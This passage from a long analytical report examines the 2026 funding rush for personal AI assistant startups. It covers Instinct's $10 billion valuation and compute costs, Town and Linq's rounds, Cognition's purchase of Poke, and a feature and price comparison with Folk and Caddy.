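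Sacra also mentions the costs of the agent's web-browsing sessions, calls and texts, storage for what the agent remembers about each user, and human support when something goes wrong. It expects Instinct's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) to start below that of established software companies.

Instinct has several ways to spend less. The best saving Shinn reports is eightfold, on background jobs, but that would still only reduce a hundredfold increase to a twelvefold one. 投中网 adds that the company gives simple jobs, such as pulling a date out of an email, to cheaper models. In Instinct's internal tests, some of the cheaper setups came close to the strongest models on measures of user experience. The company also uses distillation, training a small model to imitate the output of a large one. If these savings multiply, free service becomes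 much more plausible, but the evidence for them comes only from Instinct.

Capacity is a separate problem from cost. At 10 percent growth a day, demand for computing nearly doubles every week, while new machines take months to arrive. 虎嗅网 writes that if Instinct buys twice the computing it needs today, it runs out in about a week, and if it buys ten times as much, it has to spend a great deal of money up front. Even the tenfold capacity would last only 24 days.

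Instinct hit this limit in September. At busy times it told users that the service was at capacity and that replies might be slower, Nexithon Technologies reports. The Information wrote before the round that the shortage could lead to new funding, which came within weeks. So the investors were probably paying in part to help Instinct get more computing capacity.

A billion dollars would not last long at the scale Shinn talks about. It comes to $10,000 each for 100,000 users, enough to run almost any assistant for years, but only $10 each for 100 million users. If Instinct did reach that scale quickly, it would need either commissions or another very large round almost immediately.

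### The case for $10 billion and the case against

龙 and Nexithon Technologies both quote Shinn in their reports on the round, but neither quotes Sequoia, Benchmark or Coatue explaining the price. Shinn himself makes the most ambitious case for the investment. He calls personal agents possibly the most exciting software race ever and expects the winner's market to be worth trillions of dollars.

Nexithon Technologies, though sceptical, gives a more useful version. People decide many times a week where to spend money on restaurants, groceries, bills and travel. If they get used to asking an agent first, the agent's owner stands between them and nearly every merchant. On this view, the $10 billion buys a chance at a very large business that may never exist, and current revenue is nearly irrelevant.

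A rough calculation shows what an investor has to believe. If Instinct reaches 100 million users who each spend $3,200 a year through it, the lower of the two estimates above, a take rate of 3 percent on that $320 billion would bring in $9.6 billion a year. A company with that revenue could well be worth $100 billion. If the chance of getting there is one in ten, and the company is otherwise worth nothing, the break-even price is $10 billion, before allowing for the years of waiting and the new shares Instinct would have to sell along the way. Investors who paid this much must think that the odds are better than one in ten or that the company could be worth more than $100 billion.

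Instinct's rapid growth also makes the rise in its valuation since August less strange. A valuation of $10 billion for 100,000 users is $100,000 per user, which is hard to justify when each might generate $1,000 a year in commissions. But if Instinct really grew by 10 percent a day for the 33 days between the two announcements, its user base multiplied by 23 while its valuation quadrupled. The September investors would then have paid less than a fifth as much per user as the August ones. Growth was probably slower in some of those weeks, so the true discount is smaller. Similarly, a valuation of 100 times revenue falls to about ten times after 24 more days at that pace. This argument calls for caution, because an investor who expects the growth to last another month can justify almost any price, and user counts from October suggest it may not have lasted two more weeks.

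Critics focus on Instinct's lack of revenue. Colliander (2026), in *Inget pris, inga intäkter* ("No price, no revenue"), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, noted during the negotiations that the valuation was set to quadruple in three weeks for a service that was free and closed to the public. Nexithon Technologies cites the data firm Dealroom, which ranked the round in the top percentile of 1,750 American Series C deals in business software. The comparison is slightly off because Instinct makes a consumer product, but companies raising a Series C usually have paying customers.

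Nexithon's other objections are that computing costs rise with use while the service stays free, that Meta offers a free rival, and that one serious mistake with a message or a payment could make people stop relying on the agent. The first seems the most serious for the valuation. A social network can wait years to make money because an extra user costs it very little, but each new Instinct user adds computing work around the clock. Rapid growth makes Instinct more valuable only if the average user eventually brings in more than that work costs, and Instinct has not yet collected its first commission.

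## Did the September round start the rush of investment?

Instinct's Series C came too late to have started the rush. Investors were already competing to fund personal assistants in August, a month before the announcement. The round may have encouraged more investment, but few later deals are known. The largest went to Town, which had been discussing the same price since August.

The table lists investments reported in 2026 in personal assistants other than Instinct and Poke. It also includes Linq, which sells these companies access to messaging channels. The list is incomplete, particularly for the last two months, because small startups often announce their funding late or not at all. Dashes mark missing details.

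| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq (messaging supplier) | February | $20 million | – | TQ Ventures | Closed |
| Town | 3 June | $55 million | – | Andreessen Horowitz | Closed |
| Town | 27 August | – | About $1 billion | Index Ventures | In talks |
| Town | 3 September | – | About $1 billion | Forerunner and Menlo, replacing Index | In talks |
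| Ollie | 8 September | $7.5 million | – | – | Closed |
| *Instinct announces its Series C* | *28 September* | | | | |
| Town | 19 October | $108 million | $1 billion | Forerunner and Menlo | Closed |
| Linq (messaging supplier) | 18 November | $90 million | Over $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | Closed |

The closed deals in the table total $82.5 million in the nine months before 28 September and $198 million in the ten weeks after it, which could suggest that the September round drew money in. But more than half of the later money went to Town. If Town's last round is counted from August, when the $1 billion price was already under discussion, the earlier total rises to $190.5 million and the later one falls to $90 million. The weekly pace is still faster after September, at about $9 million compared with $5 million, but only because of a single investment in Linq.

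The closed deals in the table total $280.5 million, less than a third of what Instinct raised in its Series C, so most of the money went to Instinct. Some startups took no venture money. *Bootstrapped startup Levenza brings consumer-style personal agents to business workers* (Wheatley, 2026) described one of them in November, when investors should have been most eager if the September round had started a rush. However, Levenza may have preferred not to take venture money.

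### Town's assistants for work

Town, whose assistant builds a private wiki on each customer, is the closest thing to a test of whether the September round started the rush. Jean-Denis Greze and Tony Vincent founded it in late 2024. Greze had been chief technology officer of Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, and Vincent had directed applied AI at Google, according to Fortune (2026). Each user gets an assistant called a Townie, with its own cartoon character.

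A Townie connects to its user's email, calendar, documents and workplace software, learns from them whom the user deals with and how the user writes, and then looks for work it could take over. Forerunner Ventures' *Town*, an investor's page about the company, describes an assistant that suggests routines the user had not thought of and runs dozens of them after a month. Forerunner has a stake in Town, so the page probably describes an enthusiastic user. That user might be a venture capitalist, because some of the routines cover "deal flow", the industry's term for the investments on offer to a firm.

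In October, Town extended its product from individuals to teams. Dina (2026) reported in *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up* that one Townie can now ask another a question or hand it a job. If a sales team changes how it prepares for calls, every salesperson's Townie picks up the new method. Townies can also email and text customers and job candidates outside the company.

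This resembles Instinct's trust network and raises the same question of what one agent may share with another. Town says each Townie shares only what its user would share and asks permission when necessary. Greze told Platformer that a related plan, a company wiki built from information held by everyone's Townies, could put "people's salaries in a spreadsheet by mistake". He expects specially trained models to enforce companies' privacy rules within about five years. He also expects small companies whose staff trust one another to adopt shared wikis first.

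Town had raised $73 million by the summer. First Round Capital led an $18 million seed round, usually a startup's first large outside investment, according to Sacra's *Town*. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) then led the $55 million Series A, which also included Forerunner and which Town (2026) announced on 3 June. Instinct was still in private testing at the time. In a post about the investment, a16z predicted that personal assistants would be "one of the defining consumer software categories of the next decade". The firm had started paying attention to Town when it turned up in the firm's own circles and group chats.

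Less than three months later, Town was in talks at about $1 billion. Its June valuation isn't public, but startups commonly sell about a fifth of the company in a Series A, which would have valued Town at $275 million. On that assumption, its valuation more than tripled over the summer. Town's business may explain part of the rise, since it has paying customers and Dina puts its annual revenue in the seven figures. But $1 billion is more than a hundred times that revenue, and investors would hardly have paid so much for an office assistant unless they expected the whole field to grow very large.

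### Index on both sides

Index Ventures was supposed to lead Town's new round. The day before that news came out, Axios (2026) listed Index as a co-lead of Instinct's $250 million Series B. Renbarger and Newcomer wrote that they were surprised to find the same firm behind both startups "at the heart of the personal agent frenzy".

Venture firms usually avoid backing direct competitors. A lead investor often takes a board seat, sees the company's accounts and plans, and helps it recruit and find customers. If the investor does the same for a rival, the founder has good reason to hold information back, and may wonder which company will get the better introductions.

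One investor defended Index to Renbarger and Newcomer by pointing out that Greylock had once invested in both Facebook and LinkedIn. Facebook was for friends and LinkedIn was for work. Instinct is likewise a consumer product and Town an office one, but they overlap far more than the social networks did. Both assistants read a person's email and calendar, and both are popular with founders and investors. Some small businesses already let Instinct handle their purchasing, and Andreessen Horowitz wrote in June that Town had to "live across your whole life". If each assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about a person, few people will want to train two.

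Index would not have been the first firm to own shares in both Town and Instinct. Conviction took part in Town's seed round and Series A, and SiliconANGLE names it among Instinct's early investors. Its stake in both seems to have caused no public trouble, perhaps because Conviction didn't lead either Town round and the companies were not yet famous rivals.

Index's plan to back both Instinct and Town ended about a week after it became public. On 3 September Renbarger and Newcomer updated their article to say a source had confirmed that Forerunner and Menlo Ventures were replacing Index as leaders of the Town round. The change came after Instinct "appeared upset" that Index meant to invest in both. The journalist Alex Konrad, whose story they were following up, called the reversal unusual for such a sought-after round.

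Town lost Index, its intended lead investor, but the valuation was still $1 billion when it announced the round on 19 October. Dina's list of investors does not include Index. Menlo's agreement is better evidence than Forerunner's that other investors valued Town as Index had, because Forerunner already owned Town shares.

### Money for the suppliers

Linq, which gives agents phone numbers and messaging access, raised its $20 million Series A in February, when Instinct was just starting its private test. Investors could back Linq without betting on a particular assistant. Business Alabama's *Birmingham communications startup raises $20M in Series A funding* reported that more than 100 companies were using Linq's service, including the assistants Poke and Tomo, and that they were sending more than 30 million messages a month.

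On 18 November Linq announced another $90 million in funding, led by Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Ben Horowitz is joining Linq's board. The round valued Linq at more than $1 billion, according to the Taiwanese news report *a16z 領投 9,000 萬美元 AI 通訊新創 Linq 晉升獨角獸* (葉, 2026).

Linq had by then processed more than a billion messages in total. At the February rate, it would have handled only 270 million in nine months, and the other 730 million would have required two years at that rate before February. So traffic very probably grew several times over during 2026. The total doesn't show when it grew, or how much came from assistants rather than more traditional business customers. But such growth gives investors a reason to pay more for Linq that doesn't depend on Instinct's valuation. Linq has also become an approved supplier for Apple's official business messaging channel, which is valuable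 in itself.

Smaller suppliers were also at work before the autumn. Y Combinator's *AgentPhone* describes a two-person company from the investor's spring 2026 group that lets developers give an agent its own number for texts and calls. One founder had built systems for agents on WhatsApp at Meta. Y Combinator also backs Chert, which offers software access to iMessage so businesses don't have to set up phone lines and manage the devices themselves. Neither profile gives a funding amount, so neither company adds to the totals, but AgentPhone at least shows that people were starting companies to serve these assistants months before most investors had heard of Instinct.

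### Three possible causes

The Series C at most prolonged or enlarged a rush that was already under way. Renbarger and Newcomer's article of 27 August had "investor frenzy" in its headline and described venture capitalists as being "in a tizzy" over Town and Instinct. If the Series C had started the rush, there would have been little activity before it and a burst afterwards. The burst could have begun somewhat before 28 September, because The Information reported the talks and the price in the middle of the month, but it could not have begun in August. It could also have taken until November or later to show up, because investors need time to find a company, examine it and agree on terms.

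Instinct's growth and funding in August may instead have set off the rush. In that case, deals and prices should jump from late that month. Town's price fits this well. The news about the two companies came out a day apart, too close for a newspaper report on one to have caused the other. But Index was a prospective leader of both rounds, so when it discussed $1 billion for Town, it presumably knew how fast Instinct was growing and what other investors would pay for it. Other investors may have heard as well, since talk of Instinct was already spreading through Silicon Valley.

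Better models and earlier agents such as OpenClaw could also have raised interest in the whole field. If so, money should have arrived earlier and gone to several kinds of company, including ones with no link to Instinct. Linq's February round, Town's June round and Andreessen Horowitz's prediction about personal assistants all fit this explanation. 葉 also describes a broader, gradual shift in venture investors' attention from training language models to practical products built with them. The dates show that some investors wanted to own part of this market well before August, but not whether a particular model, OpenClaw or something else convinced them.

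The dates best fit the explanation that general interest in agents brought in the early money, and Instinct's success in August then raised the price of the few companies investors considered comparable. The Series C looks more like a result of investors competing for these companies than the cause of that competition. With so few deals, though, one large unreported investment from July or October could change this conclusion considerably. Ollie's round, announced on 8 September, doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because nobody has said when its investors agreed to it.

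### What a billion-dollar round does to everyone else

Even if a very large investment in one company didn't start the rush, it can still affect the others, most simply through their valuations. Private companies have no daily share price, so investors and founders compare them with similar companies that have just raised money. A paid product valued at $1 billion can look cheap next to a free one valued at $10 billion. Yet Town's valuation stayed at $1 billion while Instinct's quadrupled. Town may have agreed its terms before investors could make that comparison, and a company that has accepted an offer normally stops looking for a higher one. A comparable startup that began negotiating in October would be a better test, but none has come to light.

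Some of the money may also have come from investors who missed the deal. A firm that wanted to own part of this market but couldn't buy Instinct shares might naturally choose Linq, which can earn money from many assistants whichever of them wins. Andreessen Horowitz, which led Linq's November round, is not among Instinct's named investors. But it had already backed Town in June, so it may well have funded Linq anyway. Its stated reason, according to 葉, was that agents work best inside the channels people already use, which was as true in February as in November.

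The same round can also deter investors. Instinct raised about nine times as much in September as Town did in its Series B, and it can spend the money on computing capacity and free service that a smaller rival can't match. A price comparison matters only to investors who believe the smaller company will survive, and those who expect a single assistant to win most of the market would have little reason to fund the one in fifth place.

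Instinct's growing list of investors also leaves its rivals with fewer firms to ask for money. Index, Benchmark, Sequoia, Coatue, Greenoaks and Conviction all have some reason to avoid upsetting Instinct, and several of them are among the firms best able to lead a large round. Index's withdrawal from Town is the only known case of a rival losing an investor this way, and Town found replacements quickly, though a less fashionable startup might not.

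It could instead look for customers that Instinct serves badly. *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a text-based assistant that coordinates a family's schedules, meals and payments, with strict privacy rules. Instinct allows only one person per account, so Ollie has an opening for now. Ollie's backers put in less than a hundredth of what Instinct raised three weeks later. Ollie will find out how much the Series C changed investors' minds when it next raises money, especially if Instinct has added household accounts by then.

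## What did Poke do first, and why was it sold?

Poke, a text-message assistant, became available to its first users in September 2025, about five months before Instinct began its private test, and opened to everyone in March 2026. Text.ai had put a chatbot into people's text threads earlier, but Poke could also read their email and text them without being prompted. Poke's maker, The Interaction Company of California, had ten employees in Palo Alto and was led by Marvin von Hagen. On 23 July 2026, Cognition, the startup that makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the company. Five weeks later, investors valued Instinct at $2.5 billion.

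### Haggling with the Bouncer

Poke's early users each had to negotiate a monthly price with the Bouncer, a chatbot persona. Fees in this period ran from $10 to $30 a month, according to AllMind AI, an automated financial news service. The highest quote Heath heard of was $136,000 a month, to a billionaire, who paid it.

Bargaining let the company charge rich users more and gave people a story to tell their friends. It was a poor test of demand, because a price agreed in a game with a chatbot is weak evidence of what the same person would pay in the sixth month. The Bouncer also caused trouble for people who had already agreed a price with it. Poke's *Release Notes* (2026) mention a bug, fixed in December 2025, that sent several users back to it. The company dropped the Bouncer and the waitlist on 19 March 2026, according to Releasebot's *Poke Release Notes* (2026), a dated copy of the company's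 announcements.

### From email to recipes

Poke began with email and grew into a general assistant. By April people were using it for medication reminders, fitness tracking, smart-home control and sports scores, according to the news site Claw Times. They could reach it over iMessage, SMS and Telegram, and in some countries over WhatsApp. It relied on Linq for iMessage, and in June Apple also approved it for the official business channel.

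According to Mintlify's *Poke*, a third-party description, the user talks to a single agent, which hands work to several "execution agents" and passes on their results. The software labels every incoming message by type and gives the user's own texts the highest priority. If an email or a scheduled trigger prompts an action, the user has to approve it, which makes sense because anyone can send an email.

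Besides email and calendars, the company offers connectors to a dozen outside services, including the note-taking program Notion and the spending tracker Ramp. Half are tools for programmers, such as GitHub. Poke's *Managing Integrations* also explains how to add others through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software.

The easiest way to add a connector is a recipe, a template that bundles the connector with an automation and some set-up questions. With a recipe for the project tracker Linear, a user logs in once and can then get a summary of their assigned tasks every morning. Users can also describe their own automations in plain language and share them as recipes. AllMind AI reports that the company paid creators between ten cents and a dollar for each person they brought in. Perez reviewed Poke after a week, having set up daily meal plans with reminders to prepare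 ingredients before lunch, and a message that warned people when Perez was running late.

A dollar is very little to pay for a new user, but the people creators were paid to bring in would also add to the company's running costs. A recipe that runs every morning uses computing each time, even if nobody reads the result. In December 2025 the company had already started prompting users to review recurring automations they no longer acted on.

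Poke's choice of model depends on the user's plan. *Choose a plan to get started*, a page from Poke, lists three plans. The free plan includes connectors to email, calendars and other apps. Pro adds automations that run in the background in real time, and it uses frontier models, the most capable available, for complex tasks, so the software has to estimate how hard a task is before it picks a model. Ultra uses frontier models for every action.

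### Calls, payments and approval

Poke could do fewer things than Instinct for most of the time before it was sold. Its welcome page lists reading, searching and drafting email, scheduling, reminders and web search, but no calls or purchases. In June, Yopedia, an anonymous wiki, stated explicitly that Poke could not make phone calls or carry out financial transactions, and that it needed approval to email outsiders, delete things or send invitations. The wiki is weak evidence, but these limits fit the official list.

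In November 2025 the company also fixed a bug that trapped some users in repeated approval requests while drafting emails. Other fixes that winter dealt with wrong attendees on calendar events and reminders that arrived on Pacific time wherever the user was. These faults are small, but they would matter more in an assistant that could also spend money.

On 25 June 2026 the company got around the limit on calls with Poke Human, a service in which hired people handled difficult jobs such as restaurant reservations, phone calls, orders and ride bookings. It came with the $199-a-month Ultra plan. Users can also have software make the calls through a connector, described in Bland's *Poke*, that gives the assistant its own phone number.

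The company charged Poke Human users for their purchases with no markup, whereas Instinct plans to keep its service free and take a commission from the merchant. Without a commission, Poke Human's $199 fee had to cover everything. If the person making the calls costs $20 an hour and a subscriber asks for one twenty-minute job every working day, the labor comes to about seven hours a month, or $147. That leaves $52 for running the most expensive models on every request. The plan could make money on subscribers who rarely asked for a human, but the people most willing to pay $199 are probably those with the most errands.

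### Did Poke run out of money?

General Catalyst led the company's $15 million seed round in 2025, at a valuation of $100 million according to COINTURK FINANCE. In April 2026 Spark Capital invested another $10 million. That round valued the company at $300 million post-money, according to Ben's Bites' *Poke, an AI agent that lets users automate tasks via text message*, which cites TechCrunch. At that valuation, Spark's money bought about 3 percent of the company.

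Usage was high for a company with so little money. Hundreds of thousands of people exchanged more than 100 million messages with Poke in three months, according to Malhotra, who writes a newsletter about fast-growing startups. That is about 33 million messages a month, or roughly one to six per user per day. The monthly figure is higher than the one Linq reported for all its customers together in February, although some of Poke's messages went through other channels. People most often used Poke for email, reminders and to-do lists.

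Malhotra writes that Poke lost money on every message and never made a profit. The newsletter doesn't give a source for the losses, but they would fit the company's priorities in April, when von Hagen said it wanted growth and that making money was "really secondary", according to ChatAI's *New AI Agent ‘Poke’ Brings Automation to iPhone Messages and SMS* (2026).

The losses could plausibly have left the company short of money, but this is unproven because it hasn't published what a message costs. At one cent each, 33 million messages would cost $330,000 a month, and $25 million would last for years. At ten cents, they would cost $3.3 million a month, and the same money would last less than eight months. Some of the $25 million had already been spent before the public release.

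On June 18 the company launched Ultra, which let subscribers pay for extra usage once they had used up their credits, so the heaviest users would no longer cost the company more than they paid. The sale came five weeks later, too soon for Ultra to have changed the company's finances much.

### Why Cognition bought it

Malhotra reports that von Hagen confirmed a price in the low nine figures and that the other terms stayed private. "Low nine figures" probably means between $100 million and $300 million, so the company most likely sold for less than its April valuation. At $200 million, the price would have been a third below that valuation, but the seed investors would still have made a good profit. Spark probably at least got its money back, because venture investors usually have the right to be repaid before founders and employees.

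Devin writes software, and programmers assign it work much as they would to a colleague. According to Malhotra, it handled one pull request (a package of proposed code changes) at a time. Von Hagen said the plan was for Poke to direct several Devin sessions at once and carry memory from one to the next. A programmer could then text Poke and let it divide up the work.

Malhotra thinks Cognition was mainly buying Poke's personality, the slang and jokes that made people text it like a friend, along with the team that created it. The price supports the part about the team, because Cognition paid $100 million or more for a company with about ten employees and little revenue. A year earlier, it had paid an estimated $250 million for Windsurf, a coding software maker with $82 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350 corporate customers.

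Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, made a related argument in November, when he told Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, that the more AI can do, the more ways people need to communicate with it. This would explain why a coding company wanted to buy a texting company, though Wu was promoting a new product at the time.

The two companies also had close ties. Wu and co-founder Walden Yan had personally invested in Poke's maker before Cognition bought it. General Catalyst, which led the seed round, was also one of three firms that led Cognition's funding round of over $1 billion, announced in *More Devins in More Places* (2026) in May. That round valued Cognition at $26 billion, so even a price of $200 million was less than 1 percent of its value. Von Hagen may never have looked for other buyers, since Cognition already had these ties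 and could easily afford the purchase.

### Poke since the sale

Cognition planned to leave Poke unchanged until the end of 2026, with von Hagen's team still running it. In 2027 the assistant would start using Cognition's own model, SWE-1.7, for some tasks. Malhotra was sceptical because Cognition had made a similar promise about Windsurf, then within three weeks laid off 30 people and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. The comparison is imperfect, since Windsurf's leaders had already left for another company.

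On 17 November, earlier than that timetable suggested, Cognition launched the first joint product, Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents on projects lasting days or weeks. A Bot joins a team's Slack, remembers earlier work and contacts people when it needs a decision. Colleagues can also reach it over iMessage. Shao reports that it incorporates technology from Poke's maker. Cognition took less than four months to build what von Hagen had described.

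The personal assistant seems to have received less attention. Releasebot lists four major updates in June, then nothing until the announcement of Devin Bots on 17 November. Since March the company had announced only major changes, so smaller improvements could be missing from the list. The November announcement also revives the Bouncer's game by inviting people to convince Poke how many free credits they deserve.

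Poke's new owner, Cognition, can afford to keep it running. By November Cognition was valued at $48 billion and its annual revenue rate had passed $1 billion, although The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* suggests it is also spending heavily. It is less certain that Cognition wants to keep Poke going. It earns its money from programmers, so it has little reason to subsidise a service that makes meal plans, and its promise to leave Poke alone expires in a few weeks.

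### Why was Instinct worth so much more?

Poke was ahead of Instinct on several of the usual measures of a startup's progress.

| | Poke at its sale, July 2026 | Instinct at its Series C, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First users | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Who could join | Anyone | People with an invitation or a place from the waitlist |
| Users | Hundreds of thousands | About 100,000 |
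| Price to users | Free, with paid plans up to $199 a month | Free |
| Money raised | $25 million | $1.35 billion |
| Value of the whole company | Probably $100–300 million | $10 billion |

Instinct's valuation per user was about 70 to 900 times Poke's price per user, depending on where Poke's figures fall in those ranges. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because Cognition bought all of Poke, while Instinct's investors bought about a tenth of a company that might become enormous. But that tenth cost more than three times the most Cognition is likely to have paid for Poke.

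Poke had more users, so the number of users can't explain the gap. The speed of growth might explain it, if investors believed Shinn's figure of 10 percent a day. AllMind AI mentions a tenfold rise in Poke's sign-ups, but a public launch can produce a jump like that without lasting growth. Without a daily growth figure for Poke, this explanation remains untested.

Differences in what the agents could do are a better-supported explanation. Instinct's agent could buy things on almost any website, and its users were already spending heavily through it. Poke worked mostly through connectors, and its users mainly wanted help with email and reminders. People will pay something for that help, but it doesn't put the company between shoppers and merchants. That position is the best argument for Instinct's valuation. In June, Poke Human filled part of the gap with human labour, which would be expensive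 to provide to millions of people.

Pricing looks less important. Both companies had a free service, and both founders talked about reaching a billion people before worrying about profit. If anything, Poke's paid plans should have reassured investors, unless weak sales showed how little people would pay. That is possible, since Malhotra writes that the company itself said it struggled to bring in revenue.

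Timing is the explanation with the strongest evidence, though that evidence is circumstantial. Town's valuation probably more than tripled between June and late August, and the same rise would have taken Poke from $300 million to about $1.1 billion. Poke might not have done as well as Town, which had business customers, and it would have had to pay for its computing in the meantime. But von Hagen sold Poke just before investors started bidding up the few similar companies, and in July there was little sign that they would.

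High running costs help explain why Poke's maker needed a richer partner, but not why it sold to one instead of raising money from investors. Instinct was also short of computing capacity, but it raised $1 billion. Poke's sellers may also have ended up with more than the sale price. If they took $200 million in Cognition shares at the May valuation, those shares would have been worth up to about $370 million by November.

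## How do Folk and Caddy differ from Instinct and Poke?

Folk is more like Instinct. It has its own cloud computer, browses the web and phones businesses, but returns control to the user when a website asks for a login or a payment. Caddy is more like Poke, since it mainly watches calendars, chats and tasks and texts its user when something needs attention. Unlike Instinct, both let anyone sign up. The companies behind them are also tiny, with three people at Nozomio, which makes Folk, and five at Caddy, according to Y Combinator's *Caddy*.

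### What Folk does

Users can text Folk over iMessage or Telegram. WhatsApp also worked in some regions by 11 October 2026, when Pally (2026) compared Folk with Pally's own assistant. Folk doesn't support RCS, so Android owners need Telegram or WhatsApp. Signing up takes about five minutes, according to Folk's *getting started*, and includes an optional step for connecting Gmail and Google Calendar.

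That step used to be much harder. In an older Folk help page, *frequently asked*, Nozomio told users to create their own access credentials in Google's developer console and paste them into the chat, and admitted that this was annoying. Nozomio also said there that it had built Folk on Hermes, an existing open-source agent, which helps explain how such a small team can offer so much.

Folk's cloud computer runs around the clock, so the agent can continue a long job, such as Folk's example of apartment hunting, after the user puts the phone down. The agent can also watch a flight for schedule changes or a product for a price drop, join a video call and write up the notes, or research nearby places for a good haircut. If users share their location, it can remind them of something when they reach a particular place. Some early customers are clearly technical. One quoted on Folk's home page has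 the agent log in to a laptop and monitor AI model training day and night.

Folk is also meant to be entertaining. According to Pally, it mocks users' spending on food delivery and runs prediction games with play money in group chats. Poke has its own slang and jokes, but Pally considers Folk's personality its main selling point.

Nozomio's comparison of Folk with Poke isn't reliable. Nozomio claims in Folk's *frequently asked questions* that Folk, unlike Poke, runs scheduled tasks on its own, but Poke's recipes do this too. Folk's cloud computer is a more important difference, because Poke works mostly through connectors.

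Like Instinct, Folk lets friends' agents interact. Users invite friends by phone number, and the friends must already use Folk. A user can then text "ask maya's folk to find sushi for Friday". Maya sees the exact request and approves or declines it before her agent does anything. The friend who asked learns only whether the job got done.

These rules are clearer than anything Instinct has said about its trust network, but they can't apply literally to every job. Folk suggests using the feature to find a weekend when everyone is free, and the answer necessarily reveals something about each person's calendar. The approvals also bring back some of the waiting that the feature is supposed to remove. If four people plan a dinner, three of them have to tap a button on their phones before their agents can help.

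Folk has become much cheaper since it launched. It first offered a Pro plan for $20 a month, marked down from $40, and a Max plan for $100 with better models. Pally found that by October it had a free plan with every feature and a Pro plan for $9.99, although some of Folk's help pages still list the old prices. Competition is a likely reason, since Instinct and Pally are both free.

The free plan includes unlimited chat but only three background routines, such as a daily check of apartment listings. Pro removes that limit and uses a better model. Poke also charges for heavy use of real-time automations, whereas Instinct doesn't charge for this background work.

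### Who makes Folk?

Nozomio is a San Francisco startup from Y Combinator's Summer 2025 group, and Arlan Rakhmetzhanov is its chief executive. It launched Folk on 1 June 2026, according to *folk* (2026), the listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt. A separate company, also called folk, sells customer-management software for sales teams. The two are easy to confuse because the sales software also has AI assistants and connects to WhatsApp, features listed in that company's *Pricing*.

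Nozomio has raised a $6.2 million seed round led by the venture firm CRV. Nozomio's job advertisement *Short-Form Content Creator* lists Y Combinator, its founder Paul Graham, Spotify's chief technology officer, and the founders of the dating apps Tinder and Hinge among the other backers. The money has to pay for two products, Folk and Nia, and Nozomio announced the round on Nia's website, so the investors weren't necessarily investing because of Folk.

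The advertised job pays between $600 and $10,000 a month for making short marketing videos. Shinn says Instinct hasn't needed to spend anything on marketing.

### Caddy's move off the desktop

Caddy's founders, Connor Waslo and Rajiv Sancheti, spent four years at Loom, which makes software for recording video messages at work. Waslo led product and Sancheti led design for its AI features. They started Caddy in New York in 2025 and joined Y Combinator's Fall 2025 group.

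Their first product was a Mac app that people used by holding down a key and talking. In action mode, a user could ask it to create a ticket in the project tracker Linear, a Slack message or a calendar entry. In dictation mode, it typed whatever the user said into any text box. The founders wanted to save people from switching between apps, and expected founders and other heavy users of workplace software to try the app first.

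The app could also see the screen, so if a user with an email open said "follow up on this", it could work out what "this" meant. The founders complained that Siri and Alexa could not do that.

But people had to install the app, it worked only at a desk, and the founders hardly used the assistant until they moved it to iMessage. Linq, which supplies Caddy's messaging, argues that email and Slack did less well because people associate email with spam and chores, while Slack suits an assistant for work but not one that also helps at home. Voice returned as audio messages, which users can send to Caddy while they are out.

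Caddy probably lost its view of the user's screen when it moved to texting. Its current website doesn't mention screen access, and texting alone doesn't provide it. A user who texts "follow up on this" may therefore have to explain what "this" is. Instinct avoids the problem if the user lets it monitor the screen.

Caddy now looks for commitments across a person's apps, such as an unanswered email, a forgotten to-do item or a promise made in a chat. When it finds one that needs attention, it texts the user the background and a suggested next step. The user answers in the thread, and according to Caddy, the assistant then drafts a reply, keeps track of what remains or takes the first step. It also sends a morning summary of the day's meetings, deadlines and personal plans.

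Users can also start tasks themselves. In one example on Caddy's home page, a user sends a voice message asking it to accept an invitation to Taylor's birthday and remind them the next day to buy a gift. Other examples include adding a colleague's notes to a project document and fitting a meeting into the afternoon. Users can add Caddy to a group chat, too.

It isn't clear how much Caddy finishes by itself. The company writes in its Y Combinator profile that Caddy can complete a job if the user has no time, but its website mostly describes Caddy preparing work for the user to approve.

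### The four assistants compared

The table combines what the four companies have published with the reporting described in earlier sections. Folk's and Poke's prices are from October 2026.

| | Instinct | Poke | Folk | Caddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | iMessage, WhatsApp, email, phone | iMessage, RCS, Telegram, WhatsApp | iMessage, Telegram, phone, WhatsApp in some regions | iMessage, RCS |
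| Main abilities | Email, calendar, purchases, using websites on a cloud computer | Email, calendar, reminders, web search, recipes | Email, calendar, flight and price alerts, meeting notes, using websites on a cloud computer | Calendar, reminders, tasks, drafting replies |
| Calls businesses | Yes | Through hired people on the Ultra plan, or software from Bland | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Pays for things | Yes, with a stored card | Through hired people on the Ultra plan | Yes, if the user approves the payment | Not disclosed |
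| Messages first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended user | Everyone, though early users are mostly founders, investors and executives | People without technical skills | Everyone, especially groups of friends | People with a lot to do at work and at home |
| Price | Free | Free, $19 or $199 a month | Free or $9.99 a month | Free to start |
| Funding | $1.35 billion | $25 million before its sale | $6.2 million, shared with Nia | Y Combinator, amount not disclosed |
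| Owner | Spear Street Technology | Cognition | Nozomio | Independent startup |
| Release status | Invitation or waitlist | Open to anyone | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |

InternetUA's *Apple інтегрує сторонній ШІ в iMessage* (2026) describes Poke as a simpler alternative to systems like OpenClaw. Folk and Caddy are also easy to use, so simplicity no longer sets Poke apart.

Folk has most of Instinct's features, although Instinct has raised more than 200 times as much money. Friends who used Folk could already link their agents when it launched in June, and Instinct may have added its trust network later. So the features can't explain Instinct's $10 billion valuation. Its reported purchase volume is a better explanation, because nothing suggests that Folk's users spend on that scale. Instinct may also complete more of the jobs it starts, but neither company seems to have published a success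 rate, and a feature listed on a website may not work reliably.

### Cancelling a subscription

Suppose someone pays $15 a month for a video service they no longer watch. The service lets logged-in customers cancel on its website. How much of the job could each assistant do, judging by its documented abilities?

If the user asked, Instinct could do all of it, including the login and any verification code sent by email, unless a CAPTCHA stopped it. Dotson lists cancelling forgotten subscriptions among its uses.

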